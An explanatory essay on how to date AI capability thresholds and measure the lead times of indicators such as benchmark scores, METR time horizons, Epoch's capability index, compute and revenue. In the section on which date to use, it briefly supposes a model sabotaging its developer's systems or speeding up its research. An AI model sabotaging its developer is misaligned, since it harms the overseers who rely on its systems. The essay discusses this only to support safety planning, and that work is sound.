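# Leading and Lagging Indicators of AI Capability, and How to Assess Their Lead Times

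## What makes an indicator leading or lagging

An indicator is a measurement that people use as a sign of something else. Economists sort indicators by timing. A leading indicator tends to move before the event of interest, a coincident indicator moves at about the same time, and a lagging indicator moves only afterwards and so confirms that the event has happened. In the United States, permits for new houses usually fall before a recession, industrial production falls during it, and the average length of unemployment rises once the recession is well under way.

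People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the terms "leading" and "lagging" from economics. They usually want to know when a model will cross a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that matters for some decision, such as being able to do a research engineer's job unaided. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer or government that wants them ready by then needs a measurement that changes well before the threshold is crossed. Measuring how far ahead it changes means comparing dates, which economists have done with their own indicators since the 1930s.

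### Where the distinction comes from

In the late 1930s, when the American economy was contracting sharply, a public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute, for help in spotting a recovery. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) examined 487 monthly and quarterly series and selected 71 whose timing had been fairly consistent.

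Mitchell and Burns needed a date for each recovery before they could call a series early, but a recovery spreads through an economy over a year or more. They read the trade press of each period, chose tentative dates, compared them with the upturns in individual series, and revised them until the upturns in each recovery clustered around one month. They called these months reference dates. The lead of a series at a given recovery was the number of months from its own upturn to the reference date. More generally, a reference event is the dated event against which an indicator leads or lags.

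Lead times often varied from one cycle to the next. Pig iron production turned up three months early on average over fifteen business cycles, but individual figures ranged from thirteen months early to one month late. Business failures had the longest average lead on the shortlist, yet lagged by six months in 1901. Railroad purchasing, once a strong leading indicator, stopped leading altogether. Factory employment always turned within two months of the reference date, which made it one of the most consistent series in the collection, but its average lead was zero, so it was no use as advance notice.

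Mitchell and Burns described an ideal indicator that would have covered half a century or more, led every recovery by the same interval (three months, or better six), moved smoothly, and been connected closely enough with general business that its past behaviour would probably continue. No series met the description, so they offered their list as a "registering device" rather than a forecasting machine, and told readers to watch many series together. Even this approach could fail, as it did in the autumn of 1932, when a large share of the best indicators rose along with business and then relapsed with it over the winter.

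The particular series have changed, but the grouping is still in use. The Conference Board, a private research organisation, publishes indexes of leading, coincident and lagging indicators for the United States. The leading index includes new orders and share prices, the coincident index includes payroll employment, and the lagging index includes banks' prime lending rate.

### Leading what?

An indicator is leading or lagging only relative to a particular event. For example, a company can publish a new model's score on a programming test months before customers have paid much for the model, so the score leads revenue. The same score lags the research that made the model possible.

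The signal also needs a date, which requires a rule for picking one from a data series. The rule might be "the first month in which any model scores above 30%", or the threshold might be 90%. A test may well lead an event at the 30% threshold and lag it at 90%. How the event is dated matters just as much. When a slump had two low points, Mitchell and Burns usually took the later one as the trough, and they admitted that this habit produced more leads than lags.

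### The dispute in safety science

Engineers who borrowed the terms ran into trouble largely because they left the event vague. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 drew attention to the way companies monitor major hazards. The Baker inquiry into BP's refineries and a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive both recommended leading as well as lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, showed that neither document used the words consistently. The British guide contains three different ways of sorting the same counts:

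| What the company counts | By the guide's definition | By most of its examples | By input versus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| Alarms that fail during a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the event it is compared with. For example, a failed alarm test is a leading indicator of accidents because it reveals the fault before any accident happens, but it is a lagging indicator of the fault itself because the alarm had already broken.

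Hopkins went further and argued that the labels hardly matter, and that an indicator should count events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Texas City logged 399 losses of containment (mostly leaks and spills) in 2002 and 607 in 2004. The Baker report classed such counts as lagging, yet this one rose for two years before the explosion. Where harmful events are too rare to give a meaningful rate, Hopkins would count the nearest precursor that is frequent enough. *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, his later working paper on the Macondo oil-well disaster, dropped the two terms as confusing and applied this rule. There had been 39 blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico in fifteen years, too few to show a trend, so he proposed counting "kicks", the well-control incidents that immediately precede them.

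The journal *Safety Science* published a set of replies to the 2009 paper. In *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, Mazri (2024) reviewed more than twenty contributions. Kjellen, Dyreborg and Hudson kept the distinction but disagreed about its meaning, while Woods, Wreathall and Zwetsloot preferred to discuss other topics, such as how organisations learn. Mazri attributes the confusion to borrowing the terms from economics. Economists broadly agree on what a turning point is, but a safety specialist may mean an accident, a weakening barrier, or any change in an organisation that affects risk. On this view, whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on how people use it.

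Mining records fit that interpretation. Yorio et al. (2020) followed 24,910 mines over twelve years and found that injuries and near misses, which safety managers usually classify as lagging indicators, correlated with later deaths at the same mine. Deaths also correlated with later increases in reported near misses.

For AI, naming a dated event resolves most of this dispute, but Hopkins's point about counting is harder to address. AI systems cross a given capability threshold for the first time only once, so nobody can compute a rate of crossings. Analysts have to use an earlier measure with more data points, usually test scores.

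### Benchmarks, the time horizon and the ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A frontier series plots the best score any model has reached by each date, so it can only rise or stay level. A benchmark cannot distinguish stronger models from weaker ones when they all score near 0% or all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. Different benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

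METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wanted a scale with a meaning outside the test. Its researchers Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured difficulty in human working time. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

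p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In early 2025 the leading models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. That record is much shorter than the half-century that Mitchell and Burns wanted.

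A model's time horizon is expressed in the time a task takes a person, and the model may finish the same task several times faster. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike the work in most jobs, a computer can score them automatically. A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

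METR has had to extend the scale as models improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence on public models on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) covered that update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information's report that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a human working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

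However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can be much harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans grows from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty climbs fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a concern for lead-time estimates that assume the horizon doubles steadily.

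The horizon also depends on whose tasks are used to measure it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those for real work. Naam concludes from this that the charts are wrong. A milder reading is that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks and a one-week horizon in a company's own work are separate reference events that could happen far apart in time.

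Epoch AI dealt with saturation by chaining benchmarks together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one score per model. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The expected score has this form:

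expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope specific to the benchmark. A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale, so the scale can still measure capability after the older benchmark has saturated.

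The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. New results can slightly shift the scores of old models because Epoch fits all the data at once. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

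### Lead time and usable warning

With a dated signal and a dated event, the lead time is a subtraction:

lead time = date of the reference event − date of the signal

A positive result means that the indicator led and a negative one that it lagged. (Mitchell and Burns wrote it the other way round, with a minus sign for a lead.) Somebody who has to act on the signal needs a second subtraction:

usable warning = lead time − detection delay − response time

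The detection delay is the time between the change and when it is visible in the data. The response time is how long the planned measures take.

Suppose a model's score passes the warning level on January 1, and a model crosses the capability threshold on October 1. The lead time is nine months. The people responsible for safeguards first see the score three months later, on April 1, and need four more months to install the safeguards, so they finish on August 1, with two months left.

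Those two months of usable warning would be different for other readers of the indicator. The developer that ran the test knew the result in January and would have had five months to spare. A regulator that saw the score in April and needed eight months to write a rule would have finished two months late. The nine-month lead will probably vary too. If nine months is the average of past leads that ranged from five to thirteen months, the usable warning in the example ranges from minus two months to six, and the safeguards arrive after the event whenever the lead is shorter than seven months.

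Detecting a change in an indicator also takes longer than the publication date suggests. The monthly figures available to Mitchell and Burns described the economy of a month or two earlier, and most series changed direction every two or three months, so a real upturn at first looked like any other short-term fluctuation. These delays used up most of pig iron's average lead of three months. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate an AI model, and it does not evaluate some models at all.

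### Coming earlier, predicting and causing

Showing that an indicator predicts an event requires more evidence than showing that it moved first, and showing that it causes the event requires more still, though the three claims are easy to confuse.

Saying that an indicator came before an event only describes the order of past dates, and that order is easy to find in a field where nearly everything is growing. Test scores, spending, staff numbers and user counts all rise together, so for almost any event one can find some level that each of them passed beforehand.

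An indicator predicts an event if knowing it gives a better forecast than one could make without it. Some early events don't improve the forecast at all. Crews on the Deepwater Horizon got frequent gas alerts in the weeks before the blowout, but Hopkins points out that drilling through some rocks routinely releases such gas, and that it does not signal a coming kick (a flow of fluid from the rock into the well). A normally useful indicator can also sometimes mislead. Mitchell and Burns describe a very sharp rise in American building permits in the spring of 1929, when New York builders were rushing to file plans before a new law restricted the height of apartment houses. Outside New York, permits had fallen substantially.

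If an indicator causes an ability, changing the indicator would affect the ability. Holding a barometer's needle still does not stop a storm. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's score by tuning it to a particular benchmark without bringing the broader ability any nearer. Computing power for training, however, plausibly helps produce the ability as well as preceding it, so a government that restricted the supply of chips might delay when the threshold is reached.

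An indicator that predicts an outcome without causing it can easily become unreliable once people have a reason to move it. Hopkins noticed this with safety bonuses. If a manager's pay depends on how many workers complete a training course, the manager can, without any dishonesty, shorten the course and train more people. The number of trained workers then rises but is no longer a good guide to the chance of an accident.

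## Defining and dating the threshold

Calculating a lead time requires two dates, and for AI the date of the event is usually harder to establish than the date of the indicator. For example, nobody can date when "AI can do a research engineer's job" became true without first deciding which tasks count, how reliably a model must do them and at what cost.

### Four kinds of threshold

| Definition | Example | Precision of the date |
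|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 50% on a named test | The day of the test run, for fixed test conditions |
| Time horizon | 50% success on eight-hour tasks | Three or four months either way |
| Substitution for a job | Replaces a company's research engineers | Depends on whose judgement counts |
| Rate of progress | Capability grows twice as fast as before | A stretch of months, and only in hindsight |

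A benchmark score is the easiest to date, because a run either reaches the mark or doesn't. A time horizon carries more statistical error. If the horizon grows steadily, an error in the horizon converts into an error in the date:

date error = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

Time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A factor of 2 is one doubling, so it moves the estimated date of a threshold by 131 days at METR's doubling time for models since 2023, or 89 days at its doubling time for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, a difference of two to three months at those doubling times.

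Remeasuring models can also change the date of a threshold crossing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and retested some older models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of OpenAI's earlier model o3 rose from 94 to 121. The first model past two hours was therefore o3, from April 2025, instead of GPT-5, from August. This four-month change in lead time is uncertain, because o3 passed two hours by only one minute, and a separate comparison on the same new tasks put it at 119 minutes.

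Whether a model can replace a worker is closer to what people care about, but assessing it depends on opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a survey of 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower both numbers, and it relied mainly on one officer's judgement that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The threshold had already been crossed, was perhaps three months away, or was not close, depending on whose judgement is used.

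Measuring a change in the rate of progress requires data from before and after it, so the change can only be dated in retrospect. Anthropic compared recent growth in its capability index, the AECI, with earlier growth, using three different breakpoints between the two periods. Recent growth was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast. A threshold of "twice as fast" falls inside that range, so whether it was crossed depends on the choice of breakpoint.

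In general, the definitions closest to real consequences are the hardest to date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the same trade-off among thresholds for regulation. A developer can measure training compute (the computing power used to train a model) exactly and forecast it in advance, but compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Estimates of the risk itself are still highly unreliable. The paper recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds, which fall between the two.

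### Five dates for one crossing

Even with a clear definition, a single crossing can carry at least five dates:

- the end of training, when the ability exists but perhaps nobody has noticed it
- the first internal use, when the developer's staff can put it to work
- the public release
- the first measurement, when somebody tests for the ability
- the agreed confirmation, when a body that others trust declares that the crossing happened

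They don't always come in that order. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, and then tested later versions. On April 7 it opened the model to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity and published its own test results. METR, which publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, added one for an early version on May 8.

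Suppose the threshold lies between the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and that the February version of Mythos Preview had already passed it. The signal in this example is METR's first published time horizon above four hours, which METR posted for Claude Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025.

| Date chosen for the crossing | Day in 2026 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | February 24 | 67 days |
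| Limited release and Anthropic's own results | April 7 | 109 days |
| METR's published measurement | May 8 | 140 days |

The longest lead is more than twice the shortest, even though the model and the signal are the same. Safeguards that took 100 days to build would have been ready a month after the first internal use and nine days before the limited release. Dating the signal from the release of Opus 4.5 in November would add at least 19 days to each lead.

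The release of Claude Fable 5 is a sensible date for a threshold in ordinary programming, but not for one in hacking. According to *Behold Mythos!*, this public model is identical to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, except that it doesn't answer prompts about security, biology or chemistry and gives weaker answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed the Fable models because people could misuse abilities at this level for cyberattacks or weapons.

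The right date for a threshold depends on who could cause the harm. It is the day strangers get access if the risk is that they misuse the model, and the first internal use if the risk is that the model sabotages its developer's systems or speeds up the developer's research. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside audits should cover internal use too, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

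AI has no established body to confirm when a threshold has been crossed, but the dating of American recessions suggests how slow confirmation could be. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when those recessions begin and end. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee announced turning points between 4 and 21 months after they happened, averaging about 7 months for the start of a recession and 15 for the end. It waits for data revisions, and it has not changed an announced date since 1978. In 21 months, an AI time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows almost thirtyfold. An AI body could still backdate a crossing, as the committee did in December 2008 when it dated the start of the recession to December 2007.

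### Elicitation and backdating

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) to bring out what a model can do. If testers do this poorly, the model gets a low score, and a better attempt months later can show that it had already crossed the threshold.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold, and Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to pass the threshold, at 399-fold. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. Counting that result moves the crossing from April, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to partners, to February, when it released Opus 4.6.

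*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) expresses such gains as equivalent increases in training compute. It estimates how much training compute a model without an improvement would need to match the score of a model with it, then divides that by the compute actually used. Most of the techniques it surveys were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For example, Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. If the leading developers' training compute grew fivefold a year, a fivefold gain would move the date of a threshold crossing by a year. However, the paper reports no new experiments,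 and most of the gains applied to particular kinds of task.

Newer work has focused on how much computation a model may use while it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models token budgets far above the usual ones (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget.

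| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

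The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since one correct submission was enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. People who use a model for real work often can't give it that feedback.

The effect on dates can still be very large. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' time horizon in cybersecurity, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. On that trend, a tester who kept to the smaller budget would have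 measured a 14-hour horizon about 13 months late. The larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper, so it also changes the date of crossing a threshold defined as a rate of progress.

Old models usually gain less from a larger budget than new ones do. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones as the budget grew. Backdating a 2025 model by the gain measured on a 2026 model would therefore be a mistake. The 2025 model has to be rerun, which is not always possible. METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models for its new task set, in part because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

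How far back to move the date of a crossing depends on the technique used to bring out the ability. A crossing requires both the model and the technique, so it can't predate either. A larger token budget moves the crossing back to the model's release, because anyone with access could have paid for the extra tokens then. A scaffold invented six months after the release moves it back only to the day the scaffold was invented.

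### Saturated tests and reworded thresholds

A test on which models score near 100% is still useful for dating the thresholds it has already measured, but not for dating a higher one. Suppose the longest tasks take 12 hours and the success curve has the form given earlier, with b = 1. A model with a 600-hour horizon should complete 98% of those tasks, and one with a 1,200-hour horizon should complete 99%. Telling the two apart would take a couple of thousand runs of each model, and the estimated horizons would still depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

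Several testers have reached this point. AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity tasks had none longer than 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest ones, which left the upper limit on the models' time horizons very uncertain. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic used to treat failure on a set of automated research tasks as evidence that a model was short of its threshold for automated research, but its recent models beat the best human scores on those tasks. Beating those scores doesn't show when a model crosses the threshold, because the threshold requires more than success on the tasks. A later, harder test can sometimes date the crossing, though often only to somewhere between two models.

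Rewording a threshold can change a lead time that has already been measured. Suppose an indicator gave its signal in January and a model crossed the threshold in September, a lead of eight months. The developer then adopts a looser wording, under which an older model had crossed the previous November. The lead is now minus two months, and a successful warning has become a late one. Looser wording can also turn a false alarm into a correct warning. Developers may still have good reasons to reword. Anthropic revised one of its thresholds in 2026 to fit the danger it had in mind, and believes that the new version would include several past models. To prevent such revisions from changing an indicator's past record, analysts should judge each warning against the wording in force when the signal came.

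### A rule for fixing the date

An analyst who has already seen the indicator can pick whichever date flatters it, perhaps without noticing. Writing the rule down first removes most of that freedom. Testers can settle elicitation in advance as well, and AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a structured protocol for such experiments from July 2025. A short rule could read:

1. Name the test and its version, the pass mark, and the tools, token budget and number of attempts allowed.
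2. Date the crossing to the first day on which the people who could cause the harm had access to a model that passes.
3. If a later test shows that an older model passes, move the date back, but no further than the day when both the model and the technique were available. Keep the old date beside the new one.
4. If the test saturates below the threshold, record the crossing as undated. If the wording changes, start a new record.
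5. Have someone who has not seen the indicator apply the rule and write down the date before anyone compares the two.

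## Choosing candidate indicators, from research inputs to economic effects

Once a capability threshold has a date, an analyst needs measurements that might change before that date. Most candidates measure a stage in one chain of events. AI companies buy chips and hire researchers, who run experiments and train models. The models gain skills that show up in test scores, later in usage and revenue, and eventually in productivity statistics and incident reports. Measurements of the early stages should lead the threshold, and those of the late stages should lag it.

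The chain from research inputs to economic effects is partly a loop, because revenue pays for more chips and developers now use models to do some of the research on their successors. Revenue is therefore a lagging indicator of the abilities customers are paying for and a leading indicator of the abilities it finances.

### Money, chips and research effort

Data centre construction gives some of the earliest warning because it is slow and hard to hide. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and Epoch AI tracks construction through permits and satellite images. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so outsiders can already estimate how much computing power Meta could use for models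 not yet designed.

The growth rates below come from the same page and from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, as of November 2026.

| Series | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 | 9 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× a year | 6 months |
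| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year since 2023 | 1.7 years |

If the first two rates held for three years, the largest training runs would need eight times their present share of new computing power. Developers can meet part of that need by training for longer, and Epoch AI expects the trends to last until 2030. Still, a slowdown in chip sales would be an early sign of slower growth in training runs.

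It is harder to tell when spending will add computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year, but some of that pays for leases and power contracts that will supply computing later, and some for upkeep. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Even at a leading developer, the training run that outsiders count may use only a small share of the computing power. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024.

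The link from training compute to ability has shifted once. Among ordinary language models, the ECI frontier rose by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute for the whole period. An analyst who extrapolated the older relationship from that September would have expected a rise of about 12 points over two years, but the frontier rose by about 28. Compute still mattered, but a new training method had changed how much ability each unit of compute produced.

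Outsiders can usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency only after those gains have affected AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes such gains as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, thanks to better algorithms, data and training techniques. Developers often keep these improvements secret, so outsiders have to estimate them by comparing finished models.

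Staff numbers have also become a poor measure of research effort, at least at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio was below one. An agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's, but a count of employees now leaves out a large and fast-growing part of the work.

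### Skills that unlock other skills

Many partial skills come between research inputs and a dangerous ability, far too many to watch them all. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose among them. Experts list the milestones leading to an event and draw arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. The "canaries", or early warning signs, are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block every milestone after them.

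For election manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone would first ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. If these people said that voters soon notice they are chatting with a bot, language specialists would map the skills a more convincing bot needs.

They also used interviews with 25 experts to draw a trial map for machines that match an average adult at economically relevant tasks. The map included three candidate canaries: representations that separate the parts of an input so that a system can recombine them, memory that a system can reuse and update, and the use of concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as intention. None had a test or a pass mark. Models have since become strong at grammar and mathematics, which the map placed downstream of the first canary, but nobody can calculate that canary's lead time because there is no agreed date for its arrival.

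Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, start with a dangerous, high-impact ability and identify the "precursory capabilities" it requires. They sort these into zones by how close they are to a red line (a level of risk that is unacceptable without safeguards). A precursor is worth watching because one particular danger depends on it, whereas a canary is worth watching because it unlocks many other milestones. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wants standards bodies to agree on a list of precursors and suggests that the list could also serve as a "best-guess forecasting tool".

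A skill that is necessary for an ability must come before it, but this doesn't tell us how long the gap will be. If an ability needs three skills, and models acquire them in January, June and November, the ability can't arrive before November. The January signal was correct but gave little idea of when to act, so the skill to watch is the one still missing. Experts can also be wrong about which skills are necessary, because a model may reach the same result another way. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that their method assumes some time between milestones, and that reaching a canary milestone could instead set off very rapid progress.

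Experiments on trained models can sometimes detect a partial skill before it affects ordinary scores, but outsiders can't use the result unless the developer shares it. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report precursors to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests find them. They note that OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o in 2024, nearly three months after releasing the model.

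### From test scores to everyday work

Test scores usually move before the economy does, because tests are better defined than jobs and can be run without reorganising a company. They can stop being useful quickly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the human expert score of about 90%. Many later models scored in the high 80s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, also cites a finding that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

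A combined index avoids saturation but can rise for reasons that have little to do with the threshold. GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI in September 2026 with a score of 166, but it led on mathematics and not on software engineering, so its record was less informative about automated engineering than it appeared. Models also reach high scores before they can do ordinary work well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that top its index.

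*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises the case made by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, for looking beyond benchmarks. Companies usually announce scores when they release a model, so a company could hold a much stronger model privately while the public series stays flat. Cotra would like each company to publish its highest internal score on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. She cares more, however, about what happens inside the companies. She would rather know what share of code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, and how much decision-making authority AI systems have in practice, than the share of code AI writes, which executives like to cite. If AI writes nearly all the code but people still check every line, the work can go only as fast as people can read.

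OpenAI's September figures show that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices. Epoch AI found that such spending had recently been doubling about every month. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, although people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

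Heavy use of agents shows effort more directly than progress. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than these measures, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here, a is the share of the work that agents speed up, and s is the factor by which they speed it up. If agents do half the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Computing power is another limit, and it also grew over the same period, which may explain part of the rise in experiments.

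Internal usage can still give an early signal of a new model. Spending per researcher at OpenAI jumped in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the indicator moved at most several weeks before the release. The public saw the chart on September 6, after the release, so it gave no advance warning to anyone outside OpenAI.

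Cotra disagrees with Pistillo and Stix about who should receive such data. Pistillo and Stix favour confidential reports to safety institutes, classified if necessary, because details of dangerous skills could help attackers. Cotra doubts that a small and technically understaffed agency could interpret the evidence quickly enough, or give a warning that people would believe. She prefers publication because the measures are still changing and outside researchers would need to debate what they mean. As a compromise, a third party could publish anonymous industry totals, but Cotra thinks there are so few frontier companies that readers could guess each one's numbers. Her argument for publication is stronger for productivity figures than for, say, a model's instructions on making a pathogen.

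### Revenue, productivity and incidents

Revenue comes later because customers have to find a use for a model before they pay much for it. But it is hard to fake, which is why Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark. He found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

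AI companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth speeds up, because the faster-growing companies gain market share. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd describes much the same situation, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. An analyst should check each company's growth before treating the total as a signal. A shortage of chips can also hold revenue down while demand keeps rising.

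Productivity is closer to what people care about but harder to measure. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. A later METR trial suggested that the tools made programmers faster, though problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Workers tend to overestimate their own gains. Anthropic's researchers put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, while Todd cites an outside estimate of 1.6-fold from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that national statistics did not yet show any effect from AI.

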